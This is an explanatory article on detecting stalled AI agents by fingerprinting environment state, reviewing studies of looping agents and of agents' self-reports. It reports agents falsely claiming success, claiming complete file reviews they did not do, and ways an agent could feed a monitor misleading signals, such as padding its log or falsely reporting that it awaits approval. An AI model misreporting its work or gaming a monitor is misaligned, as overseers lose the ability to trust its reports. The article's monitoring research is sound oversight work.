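# Detecting stalled AI agents by monitoring changes in their environment

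## Agents, environments and stalled runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, having another program carry it out, and reading the result. Companies use agents to write and test software, fill in web forms and operate desktop programs, sometimes for hours. An agent has stalled when its actions are still being carried out but no longer bring the task closer to completion. One way to detect a stall is to monitor the files, pages or windows the agent works on and raise an alarm when they stop changing.

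*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a stall on a production platform where agents write, test and repair software. An agent assigned to verify finished work made the same tool call, with the same contents, 54 times in eleven minutes. (A tool call is a request from the model for a program to do something, such as read a file or run a test.) Every call returned success, and the agent stopped only because a person noticed and ended the run.

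The platform had several guards that checked for errors. A common design is the circuit breaker, which cuts off a component once too many of its requests fail. None of the 54 calls failed, so a circuit breaker would not have tripped.

A timeout would have done little better. Fifty-four calls in eleven minutes is about one every twelve seconds, so an ordinary limit on the length of a single call would not have stopped the loop. A limit on the whole run would have stopped it eventually, but long runs are normal on this platform. A limit short enough to help with the verifier would also have stopped a run that took four hours and fifty-five minutes and finished with all its required checks passing.

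That leaves the step budget, the largest number of steps a run may take. The platform set larger budgets for larger jobs, which gave those jobs what Shaikh and colleagues call a proportionally large "licence to spin". A budget caps the cost of a run, but it counts useful and useless steps alike.

Shaikh and colleagues consider this the dominant way agents fail on their platform. Each action succeeds, but the actions stop changing the outcome. That ranking is their judgement, because they chose not to sort their 147 recorded incidents into categories, and the incidents come from one system that they diagnosed themselves. This one case still shows that a long stall can leave no trace in an error log. The platform now stops an agent after four byte-identical tool calls, which would have ended this loop about fifty calls earlier.

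### A disabled switch

Suppose somebody asks an agent to turn on automatic updates on a computer. The agent opens the settings window and clicks the switch. The switch is greyed out because the account lacks administrator rights, so the click does nothing, and the agent clicks again.

The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the desktop. Its *state* is its condition at one moment, including the open windows, the files on disk and the stored value of the update setting. The agent receives only a partial view of the state, called an *observation*, which here is a screenshot. The *harness*, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the program around the model that runs its actions, controls what the model sees and can stop it.

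A *step* is one action and the observation that follows it, and a *run* is all the steps in one attempt at the task. Step counts from different studies are not always comparable, because harnesses divide the work into steps differently. In *Work2Skill* (2026), for instance, a step is one turn of the model and may contain several tool calls.

A *monitor* is a program outside the agent that watches the run and can raise an alarm. To tell whether a click changed anything, it has to compare the states before and after the click. Comparing short values is easier than comparing whole screenshots or disks, so the monitor can use a *hash*, a function that turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, and with a good hash function different data almost never do. A *fingerprint* is a short value that the monitor computes from a state and uses to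 tell whether two states are the same. If *s* is the state before a step, *s′* the state after it and *h* the hash, the monitor checks whether *h*(*s*) = *h*(*s′*).

Here is how the run might go, with a monitor that fingerprints the contents of the settings window:

| Step | Action | Result from the harness | Update setting | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the settings window | Success | Off | 7c1e |
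| 2 | Click the switch | Success | Off | 7c1e |
| 3 | Click the switch again | Success | Off | 7c1e |
| 4 | Click slightly further left | Success | Off | 7c1e |

The harness correctly returns "success" each time, because the mouse did click. Only the last two columns show the problem. A monitor that reads the fingerprints can flag a possible stall by step 3 or 4, whatever the agent writes about its progress, including a claim that updates are now on (a *false success*).

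Researchers often test desktop agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop system inside a virtual machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a snapshot of the starting state and a script that scores the final state. The agent works from screenshots, sometimes with a structured description of the screen, and acts through mouse, keyboard and window operations, with a fixed limit on the number of steps.

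*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, while people had scored 72.36% in the original OSWorld evaluation. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has much longer tasks and reports an average of more than 250 steps per run, compared with fewer than 30 for the first version. Longer tasks need larger step budgets, so an agent can spend more steps stalled before the run ends.

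### Crashed, waiting, looping, stagnating

People call an agent "stuck" in several situations that need different responses.

An agent has crashed when it stops taking steps, perhaps because the harness has failed or the model's service has stopped responding. This case is easy to detect with a simple timer.

A waiting agent has handed the work to something else. For example, it might start a ten-minute software update and check the screen every thirty seconds. Several checks in a row may return the same fingerprint, but the run is healthy and the monitor should leave it alone. Some waits never end. In a deadlock, two programs each wait for the other to release a resource, so neither can continue. For the first few minutes, a monitor that looks only at the screen may be unable to tell a deadlock from a slow update.

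In a loop, the same actions or states recur. The 54 tool calls were a loop, and so are the repeated clicks on the grey switch. A loop can also have more than one stage. If the agent repeatedly opens and closes the settings window, each fingerprint differs from the one before it, but the same values keep coming back.

Stagnation is harder to recognise when the agent does not repeat itself exactly. The agent clicks the switch, tries the keyboard, searches the menus, restarts the settings program and opens a different panel. No action recurs and the screen changes every time, but updates remain off. The search might still turn up a notice that only an administrator can change the setting, which would count as progress. *Progress* is any change that brings the environment, or what the agent knows about it, closer to what the task requires. *Stagnation* is a stretch of steps in which the agent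 keeps acting without progress of either kind, and a loop is stagnation in which actions or states recur.

### Alive and advancing

Computer engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A process can run and answer messages without getting its work done. Engineers usually check that a process is still running with a heartbeat, a short message that the process sends at regular intervals.

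*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 partial failures, in which some function broke while the process as a whole survived. The sample contains 20 failures from each of five widely used server systems, including the Apache web server and the database Cassandra. In 48 cases, some function stopped making progress while the process's heartbeat module could still respond in time, so a heartbeat check could miss the failure. In 68 cases, the process could not recover without a restart or a repair. Diagnosis took a median of six days and five hours, partly because the symptoms were misleading.

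The 48% is a share of partial failures drawn from critical-priority bug reports, so it does not give the rate at which servers stall. In the same study, Lou and colleagues built checkers that regularly run reduced copies of the program's own operations, such as a write to disk, in the same surroundings as the program. Of the 22 real failures the team reproduced, the checkers detected 20, including some that a general check on the process missed, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. The best hand-written detector caught 11.

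A stuck server function usually does nothing, whereas a stalled agent is busy. The agent's behavior is closer to livelock, in which two or more processes keep changing state in response to one another without making progress, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. An agent can get stuck in a similar way when interacting with a web page that rejects every submission, or with a grey switch.

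The term "liveness" can be misleading because, in the theory of concurrent programs, a "liveness property" stipulates that something good happens during execution, for example that a process repeatedly makes progress. This matches the meaning of "advancing" used here, and a heartbeat does not establish that a process is advancing.

### Watchdogs, robots and early agent tests

The oldest device of this kind is the watchdog timer, a circuit or program that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the timer before that happens, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program crashes, it stops resetting the timer and the computer restarts. Space probes and other machines that people can't easily reach depend on such timers.

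A kick to the watchdog proves only that the code sending it is still running. If an automatic hardware signal kicks the watchdog, the kicks can continue after every task in the system has stopped. Good practice therefore requires every task to contribute to the kick. An agent's tool calls are rather like the automatic signal. They arrive on time but show little more than that the model and the harness are running.

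Robot navigation software can detect a stall by measuring the robot's movement. Nav2, a widely used package for mobile robots, includes a progress checker that by default requires a robot to move at least 0.5 metres within 10 seconds. Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also accepts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in the same time. Because the checks use the robot's position and heading, spinning the wheels on a slippery floor does not count as progress, as long as the position estimate is accurate.

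Any such threshold can be wrong for a particular robot. At the default values, a robot that drives straight ahead at less than 0.05 metres per second will fail the test even though it is working correctly. In *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, the developer ninamwa (2020) reported that navigation failed for lack of progress whenever the speed setting was too low. Conversely, a robot that drives back and forth along a corridor moves far enough to pass the test but never reaches its destination.

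In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four early agents on twelve tasks for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. They ended a run if the agent kept repeating "identical or close-to-identical commands without a significant change in the context". The context matters because an agent checking on a download repeats the same command, but its run should continue if the reported progress changes from 40% to 60%. They did not specify a number of repeats or a measure of significant change, so the people running the tests had to use a good deal of judgement.

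For one of the four agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. After a long series of actions on a simulated phishing task, the same agent finished by repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's website. All four agents ran on versions of GPT-4 or an early Claude model at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output every time. The researchers note that the looping might be sensitive to that setting. Their rates are weak evidence about agents in 2026, though the verifier's 54 calls show that agents still loop.

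### How often agent software permits endless repetition

METR had people overseeing its runs. When nobody is watching, the last safeguard is a hard limit, which agent frameworks provide. For example, LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Developers can still omit the limit, disable it, or apply it to an inner loop and leave the outer loop unlimited.

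Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, measured how often this happens. They wrote a program that reads an agent's source code, without running it, to find cycles in which the output of a model or tool can trigger another round. The program keeps the cycles that make costly calls or enlarge the stored history, then checks whether any effective limit covers the whole cycle. They applied it to 6,549 public Python repositories of agent software. It produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, or about one project in 140.

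Unlimited retries after an error or a rejected result accounted for 17 of the 68 cases, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no cap on turns for 14. One case comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template for developers. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. The history grows with each attempt, and there is no limit on the number of attempts. In 26 of the 68 cases, the decision to stop depended on the model's output.

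One in 140 is probably an underestimate of the share of projects with such loops in their source code. Hou and colleagues' program covers only eight frameworks, and it missed seven real loops that they found by checking alerts from two other methods. But a loop in the source code only makes endless repetition possible, and many of these projects may never get stuck in one.

The figure also leaves out most of the stalls described above. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that the source code does not reveal. The verifier that made 54 identical calls had a step budget, so its loop would not have counted as infinite if the budget covered it.

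## Why an agent's own report of success is a poor measure of progress

The simplest way to find out whether an agent is stuck is to ask it. A *self-report* is what the agent writes about its own progress or success, and it can take three forms. In a completion claim, the agent says that the task is finished, for example that automatic updates are now on. In a progress report, it says how far it has got while the run is still going. In an account of the work, it lists what it did, such as the files it read or the tests it ran.

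Researchers compare an agent's claim of completion with the final state of the environment, its progress reports with the state at the time of each report, and its account of the work with the harness's log of its actions. A claim of completion is a *false success* if the final state shows that the task is incomplete.

### Success claims on failed tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund when the airline's database contains neither. The customer has no reason to complain until the refund doesn't arrive.

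Advani measured how common this is using 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run succeeds only if the environment ends in the state the task requires, regardless of what the agent wrote. By this standard, 1,730 of the runs failed.

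Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. This produced 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both sets of phrases or neither. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. The phrases do not show whether the claimed action took place, so an agent that truthfully confirmed one refund but forgot a second could also count as a false success.

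The 616 cases are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. The chance that a run ended in a false claim is therefore 36% if we know it failed, and 6% if we don't know how it ended.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom (15 of 442). In telecom the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims or correct them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one such domain and it also differs from the others in other ways. The phrase search counts every transfer to a human as an honest failure, so a domain with many transfers would show fewer false successes anyway.

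The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that this model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

Advani found that agents reported success in a much higher share of failed runs, 75.8%, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An AppWorld agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. But the 75.8% depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. The full set had 8,190 runs by four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) in four agent designs. Advani dropped two of the designs because they never wrote "fail", and a status that never varies is not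 an assessment. Advani also dropped 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and 1,425 of them had reported "success".

Excluding the designs that never wrote "fail" lowered the share of failed runs reported as successes, because every failed run with a status in those designs was a false success. Excluding the silent runs raised it. The two designs that Advani kept had 1,042 silent runs, and counting them as failures without a false claim lowers the share from 76% to about 49%. Either way, a claim of success was poor evidence, since about 71% of the 2,014 "success" reports from these two designs were wrong. Stronger models succeed more often, so this last figure in particular does not carry over to agents of 2026.

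False reports of success matter more when much of the task remains undone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that embodied agents, which move around and handle objects in a physical or simulated space, falsely claimed success mostly when they had made no progress or only partial progress. Such claims were rare or absent once an agent was more than three quarters of the way through the task.

### Asking a second model

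A common alternative is a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded. To compare judges, researchers often use a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a judge gives every run a score for how likely it is to be a false success. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half. In the notation of *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026),

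AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻),

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the scores of a random positive case and a random negative one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the judge tends to rank the cases the wrong way round.

Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the run with the agent's closing message removed. In an extra condition, some of the judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the list of expected actions, and the best score was still 0.63. Lack of information therefore does not seem to be the main problem.

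Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a good judge should score them about the same, but the judges consistently rated the false successes as more complete (AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30). This suggests that confident wording raised the judges' scores whether or not the work had been done.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message to mislead them. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concludes that the judges took long and complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success. But this AUROC does not show that judges miss failures, because all 200 runs in the sample had failed, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. A perfect judge would have marked all 200 as failures and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, do suggest that something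 other than the outcome swayed some judges.

The tau2-bench result is the one that counts against model judges, but all five judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

Advani also trained a much simpler program. It counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and feeds the counts to a set of decision trees. On tasks that did not appear in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench, in about a millisecond per run against four seconds for a judge. Its usefulness depends on how many runs a person is willing to review:

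| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flagged runs that really were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

In 1,000 runs with about 70 false successes, flagging 10% would send 100 runs to a reviewer. About 50 of those would be false successes and the rest would be false alarms. The program would miss about 20 false successes.

The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, and Advani presents the classifier as four to eight times better. That ratio is not a fair comparison, because the published figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. With nearly half the runs being false successes, even a perfect method that flags a tenth of all runs cannot catch much more than a fifth of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on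 this mix, so it is a fairer measure, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.64.

The classifier performs better partly because it learns how agents in a particular setting phrase things. When Advani trained it on the airline domain and tested it on retail, or vice versa, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs to review, and says that high-stakes uses probably need a direct check of the environment.

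### Progress reports during a run

An agent claims completion at the end of a task, which a stalled agent may never reach. To detect a stall from self-reports, a monitor would need accurate reports during the task.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can accurately report their own progress. They added an instruction to tau2-bench requiring the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task. The four tags meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't show whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the agent's first change to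 the environment.

Eleven models, each with fixed settings, ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four supplied the tag at no more than about 10% of the points where it was due. The other seven nearly always included it, but several were wrong for most of the run. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time while work was under way.

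Newer models instead had trouble recognizing that a task was finished. GPT-6 Astra named the correct stage at every point in the middle of a task, but only 48% of the time after completion. (These figures ignore a formatting error in its replies that would have made every tag invalid.) Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. When these models were wrong about a finished task, they always named an earlier stage.

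Most of these errors understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, and 10% to 18% claimed completion too early. This is still a serious problem for a monitor, because a healthy run looks stalled if the tag stays at "ready to act" after the agent has changed something. An agent that does not register that it has finished may also keep working for no reason. In *Done, But Not Sure*, InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but failed to close the task in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around.

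Wang and colleagues also built 12 scripted tasks in which they could place a report at any point. In these tasks, agents mostly failed by omitting the report or by calling a tool when they should have reported. In one experiment, the researchers left a task unfinished, removed the tool for the remaining step and stated that another system was responsible for it. Across nine models, the share of points at which agents declared the task completed rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although no more of the task had been done. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An agent might reasonably have meant that its own part was done, which a monitor that reads only the tag could not distinguish from a claim that the whole task was done. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent loop that judged its own work accepted stagnation as improvement.

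Relying on an agent's own reports can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. In a further test with eight models, one harness used the agent's stage tag to decide when to stop, while another stopped when the agent made no further tool call. The first harness's completion rate was 13 percentage points lower. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Agents in the first harness also had to follow extra reporting instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

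### Noticing that nothing happened

To report its progress accurately, an agent needs the simpler ability to notice when its last action had no effect, such as a click on a greyed-out switch.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested this by freezing runs at a critical moment. In one example, an agent using a workplace chat program has just clicked to open a conversation with a second colleague. The researchers replaced the new observation with the previous one, so the window still showed the conversation with the first colleague. They then gave the whole record to a model and asked for the next step. The model will click again or try another route if it has noticed the problem; otherwise it will type the message meant for the second colleague into the first colleague's window. In one recorded case, that message concerned the second colleague's password.

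The models carried on as if the action had worked in 20.5% to 56.4% of these frozen situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so least often, and two Llama 3 models did so most often. In some of the remaining cases, the model repeated the action without noting that it had failed. If a partly correct response counts for half a point, the published averages suggest that models explicitly recognised the failure in about 32% to 58% of cases.

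The percentages are approximate because a judge model scored the answers, and in a sample from the whole benchmark it agreed with human scores about three quarters of the time. The models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still make the same mistake. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models on household tasks in 39 simulated indoor scenes. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, and after each step the model had to state whether it had made progress, changed nothing or lost ground. The models were highly prone to reporting an unchanged state as progress. They also overestimated how much they had achieved, and the overestimates grew later in the run.

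This error runs in the opposite direction from the one caused by out-of-date tags in the telecom tasks. The direction seems to vary with the task and with how the question is asked, so a monitor cannot correct progress reports simply by lowering them all.

### Accounts of the work

An agent can also misreport what it did even when nothing prevented it from doing the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this with five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a backlog of software work into a plan. Every set of files fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so length did not prevent the agent from reading every file.

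The researchers ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, 20 times on each of five tasks, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. They checked the log of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. Even so, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

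Few of the incomplete reviews came with an honest account:

| What the final report said about a review that missed files | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The two misleading groups add up to 80.4%, with the combined figure ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the GPT-5.6 variant called luna. A claim of a complete review was more likely to be false than true, because even if all 366 complete reviews came with such a claim, only 366 of 775 claims (47%) would have been correct.

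Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had at least warned their readers.

Telling agents to split the reading among subagents, copies that each take part of the job, led to more complete reviews, but it did not make the agents more honest about the incomplete ones. In the six models tested this way, 83% to 100% of the reviews that still missed files were misleading.

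The researchers suspect that training causes the misreporting, but the study did not test this. If graders see only a convincing final report, they may reward an agent for appearing to finish and mark down one that admits a gap. The study's rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results show that current agents often misdescribe long and tedious work, but they don't establish how often this happens in agent work generally.

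Reading a file usually leaves the environment unchanged, so a stall detector would need the harness's log, rather than a fingerprint of the files, to check whether a review had really taken place.

### What a report is still good for

Most of a strong agent's completion claims can be true even if they carry no information. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs and always claims success will be right 80% of the time, but a monitor will learn nothing from any single claim. A desktop agent studied in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Of its 331 completion claims, 81% were true, just above its overall success rate of 80%, and 64 of its 71 failed runs ended in a success claim.

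A better test is whether an agent's claim of success raises the probability that the agent succeeded. Some recent agents do well on this test. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. When an agent stopped, it had to state whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the physical outcome without giving the agent the result.

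| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | Success claims that were true | Failed attempts that ended in a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI harness | 73% (55 of 75) | 95% (54 of 57) | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' own harness | 49% (37 of 75) | 73% (36 of 49) | 34% (13 of 38) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code harness | 45% (34 of 75) | 73% (30 of 41) | 27% (11 of 41) |

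A success claim by GPT-6 Astra raised the chance that it had succeeded from 73% to 95%. The gain was larger for Claude Opus 5, but roughly one in four of its success claims was false. The samples are small, and the agents had an explicit way to report failure, which may have made honesty easier.

The agents' reports of failure were more reliable than their reports of success. The three agents in the table reported failure 42 times and were right in 40 of those cases. A harness can reasonably act on a report of failure by stopping the run or calling a person.

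An agent's stated confidence is a doubtful measure of its success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the chance that code written by the same model would solve its task. Across 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the actual success rate was 35%. Its AUROC was 0.58, and two other models scored 0.55 and 0.51, so their confidence barely separated good work from bad. Asking during the run did not help much. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. Telling the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate made it less overconfident, but for GPT-5.2-Codex this lowered all the estimates about equally, so it did not help identify the failures.

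Yang and colleagues found that confidence still had some value for telling correct judgements from incorrect ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that confidence scores can help to rank runs but do not work as probabilities until they are recalibrated against real outcomes. A monitor with time to check only some runs could therefore start with those with the lowest confidence scores, provided that the ranking has first been tested on that agent.

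A monitor can conveniently inspect the environment when an agent says it has finished, because the monitor then knows what to look for, such as a refund in the database or a switch set to "on". This check takes little work compared with the run. If the agent also describes what it did, the monitor can compare each item with the log.

None of this helps when the agent gives no report. In the robot tasks, 32 of the 99 failed attempts by the three agents in the table ended without a report because the agent reached its limit on tool calls or time. In those attempts, a harness that waited for the agent to report a problem would have waited until the limit was reached.

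## What makes a progress signal independent of the agent

A monitor that can't rely on the agent's reports needs information from another source. Many signals of progress that seem objective still come from the agent. For example, a progress bar that the agent updates is a self-report.

A progress signal is independent of the agent if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent cannot write the value that the monitor reads. It can affect the value only by changing the environment.
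2. A process other than the agent produces the value.
3. The value does not rest on the agent's account of its work.

A signal can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a program might copy "80% complete" from the agent's messages to a dashboard that the agent cannot edit, but the number is still the agent's own claim. A separate program might run the software tests and record genuine results, but save them in a folder where the agent can overwrite them.

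*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) sets similar conditions for the outcome measure in an experiment on website sign-ups. It also requires that nobody could work out the outcome from the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and actions and the results it received. That requirement concerns the choice of task, so a signal can be independent without meeting it.

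Independence does not make a signal useful. A clock meets all three conditions but shows nothing about progress.

### How common signals compare

| Signal | Can the agent write the value? | What produces the value? | Does it rest on the agent's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress counter that the agent increments | Yes | The agent | Yes |
| Size of a log file that the agent writes | Yes, by writing more | The operating system, from the agent's text | Yes |
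| Screenshot that the harness takes | No | The harness | Only where it shows text the agent wrote |
| Hash of the files that the harness computes | No, if the harness stores it out of the agent's reach | The harness | No |
| Database record that a separate process reads | Depends on the agent's access to that record | Usually the application | Depends on the field |

An agent can make its own log grow by writing "still working" every minute. The harness's log of tool calls is more trustworthy, because the agent can add an entry only by making a call. But an agent stuck in a loop also makes tool calls, so this log can grow without any progress.

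A screenshot is independent of the agent but incomplete. *EnvOS* (2026) points out that a booking page with faulty display code can show a new value even though the database transaction never happened. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's exact state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. Important mistakes can be tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The program also had checks written for each task, so its access to the exact state may not explain the whole difference.

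An agent can change a hash of the files by creating an empty file. The new hash reflects a real change, but that change may be worthless.

A database can also hold an agent's self-report, such as the "success" status in the AppWorld runs that Advani studied. A monitor that reads this field gets only the agent's claim, whereas a payment record in the same database may show what happened. For the greyed-out switch, the stored update setting is a good signal because the agent can change it only by turning updates on or off.

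### The Agent Status Protocol

In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way for agents to report their condition to a central server. Each agent sends regular heartbeats, which can include a progress counter.

An agent that uses the stall check must raise this counter itself whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. It also declares how long the counter may stay still. If the counter doesn't rise for that long while a task is listed as "working" or "retrying", the server marks the agent as stalled. The agent may not set or remove that label, but the server bases it on a number that the agent supplies.

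This check can detect an agent whose main program has frozen, but it would have missed the verifier that made 54 identical tool calls, because every call would have raised the counter.

The agent also reports the state of its own tasks, and the server does not require progress on a task reported as waiting for input or approval. A looping agent that wrongly reported it was waiting for approval would therefore avoid the "stalled" label.

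In the protocol, "agent" means the whole software component, so the harness, rather than the model, could increment the counter. The model then couldn't raise the counter just by claiming progress. But the counter would still measure completed steps, so the 54 calls would still have raised it. To detect that loop, the harness would have to raise the counter only when the environment changed, which departs from the draft's rule.

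The protocol accepts reports from outside the agent. If a second agent's calls to the first keep timing out, it can report this, and the server shows the report beside the first agent's own claim to be healthy. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send valid heartbeats and false states indefinitely. Their draft is a proposal for discussion and contains no measurements of how well the protocol detects stalls.

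### Can a better judge replace access to the environment?

A common argument for independent signals is that evidence of success often lies outside the transcript, so a judge that reads only the transcript cannot see it. Even a better judge would miss this evidence without access to the environment.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an example of evidence outside the transcript. An agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named, and the transcript looks routine, but the group includes someone outside the company. A judge will discover this only by looking up the group's member list.

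Setia and colleagues studied harm rather than progress, but their design is useful here because they kept the judge model the same and changed only what it could see. One version read the transcript. Another could inspect the final state of the environment but not the transcript. In 127 cases of real harm, the results were:

| Which judge caught the harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the state | 33 |
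| Only the judge that read the transcript | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

This supports the premise that a transcript often isn't enough, although the evidence wasn't always missing from it. In some of the 33 cases, the transcript recorded the harmful action, but the action looked innocent. For example, when an agent replaced a user's payment card with a decoy, the transcript showed an ordinary edit.

Inspecting the state also has weaknesses. Only the transcript judge caught ten of the harms, and in most of these the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. In another case, the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A monitor that takes a fingerprint after every step would have an earlier state for comparison. The state judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, while the transcript judge flagged 6.

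A transcript judge can see some outside evidence, because transcripts contain the results of tool calls, which come from the environment. If the agent queries a database and the harness records the reply, the judge can read that reply. The transcript may also contain clues, which Advani's word-counting program used to estimate which claims were false, though it could not confirm any of them.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same judge model is more accurate when it has access to the agent's environment. They collected 516 agent runs and answers from 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office programs. For all but the research tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then inspect with tools. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts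 that were right with the share of real successes it found. Access raised the score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Judge quality mattered as well. Without access, scores ranged from 53.5 for GPT-5.1 to 75.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, a wider spread than the roughly 13 points that access added. Gemini 3 Pro without access scored higher than GPT-5 mini with access. Shi and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Pro with access, so we don't know how much access would help a strong judge.

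The benefit also varied by task. For GPT-5 mini, it was 31 points on presentation slides but less than 2 on database tasks, perhaps because a database transcript already contains many of the relevant queries and replies. The results therefore support a more modest conclusion, that a better judge can make better guesses from a transcript but cannot confirm a fact the transcript leaves out.

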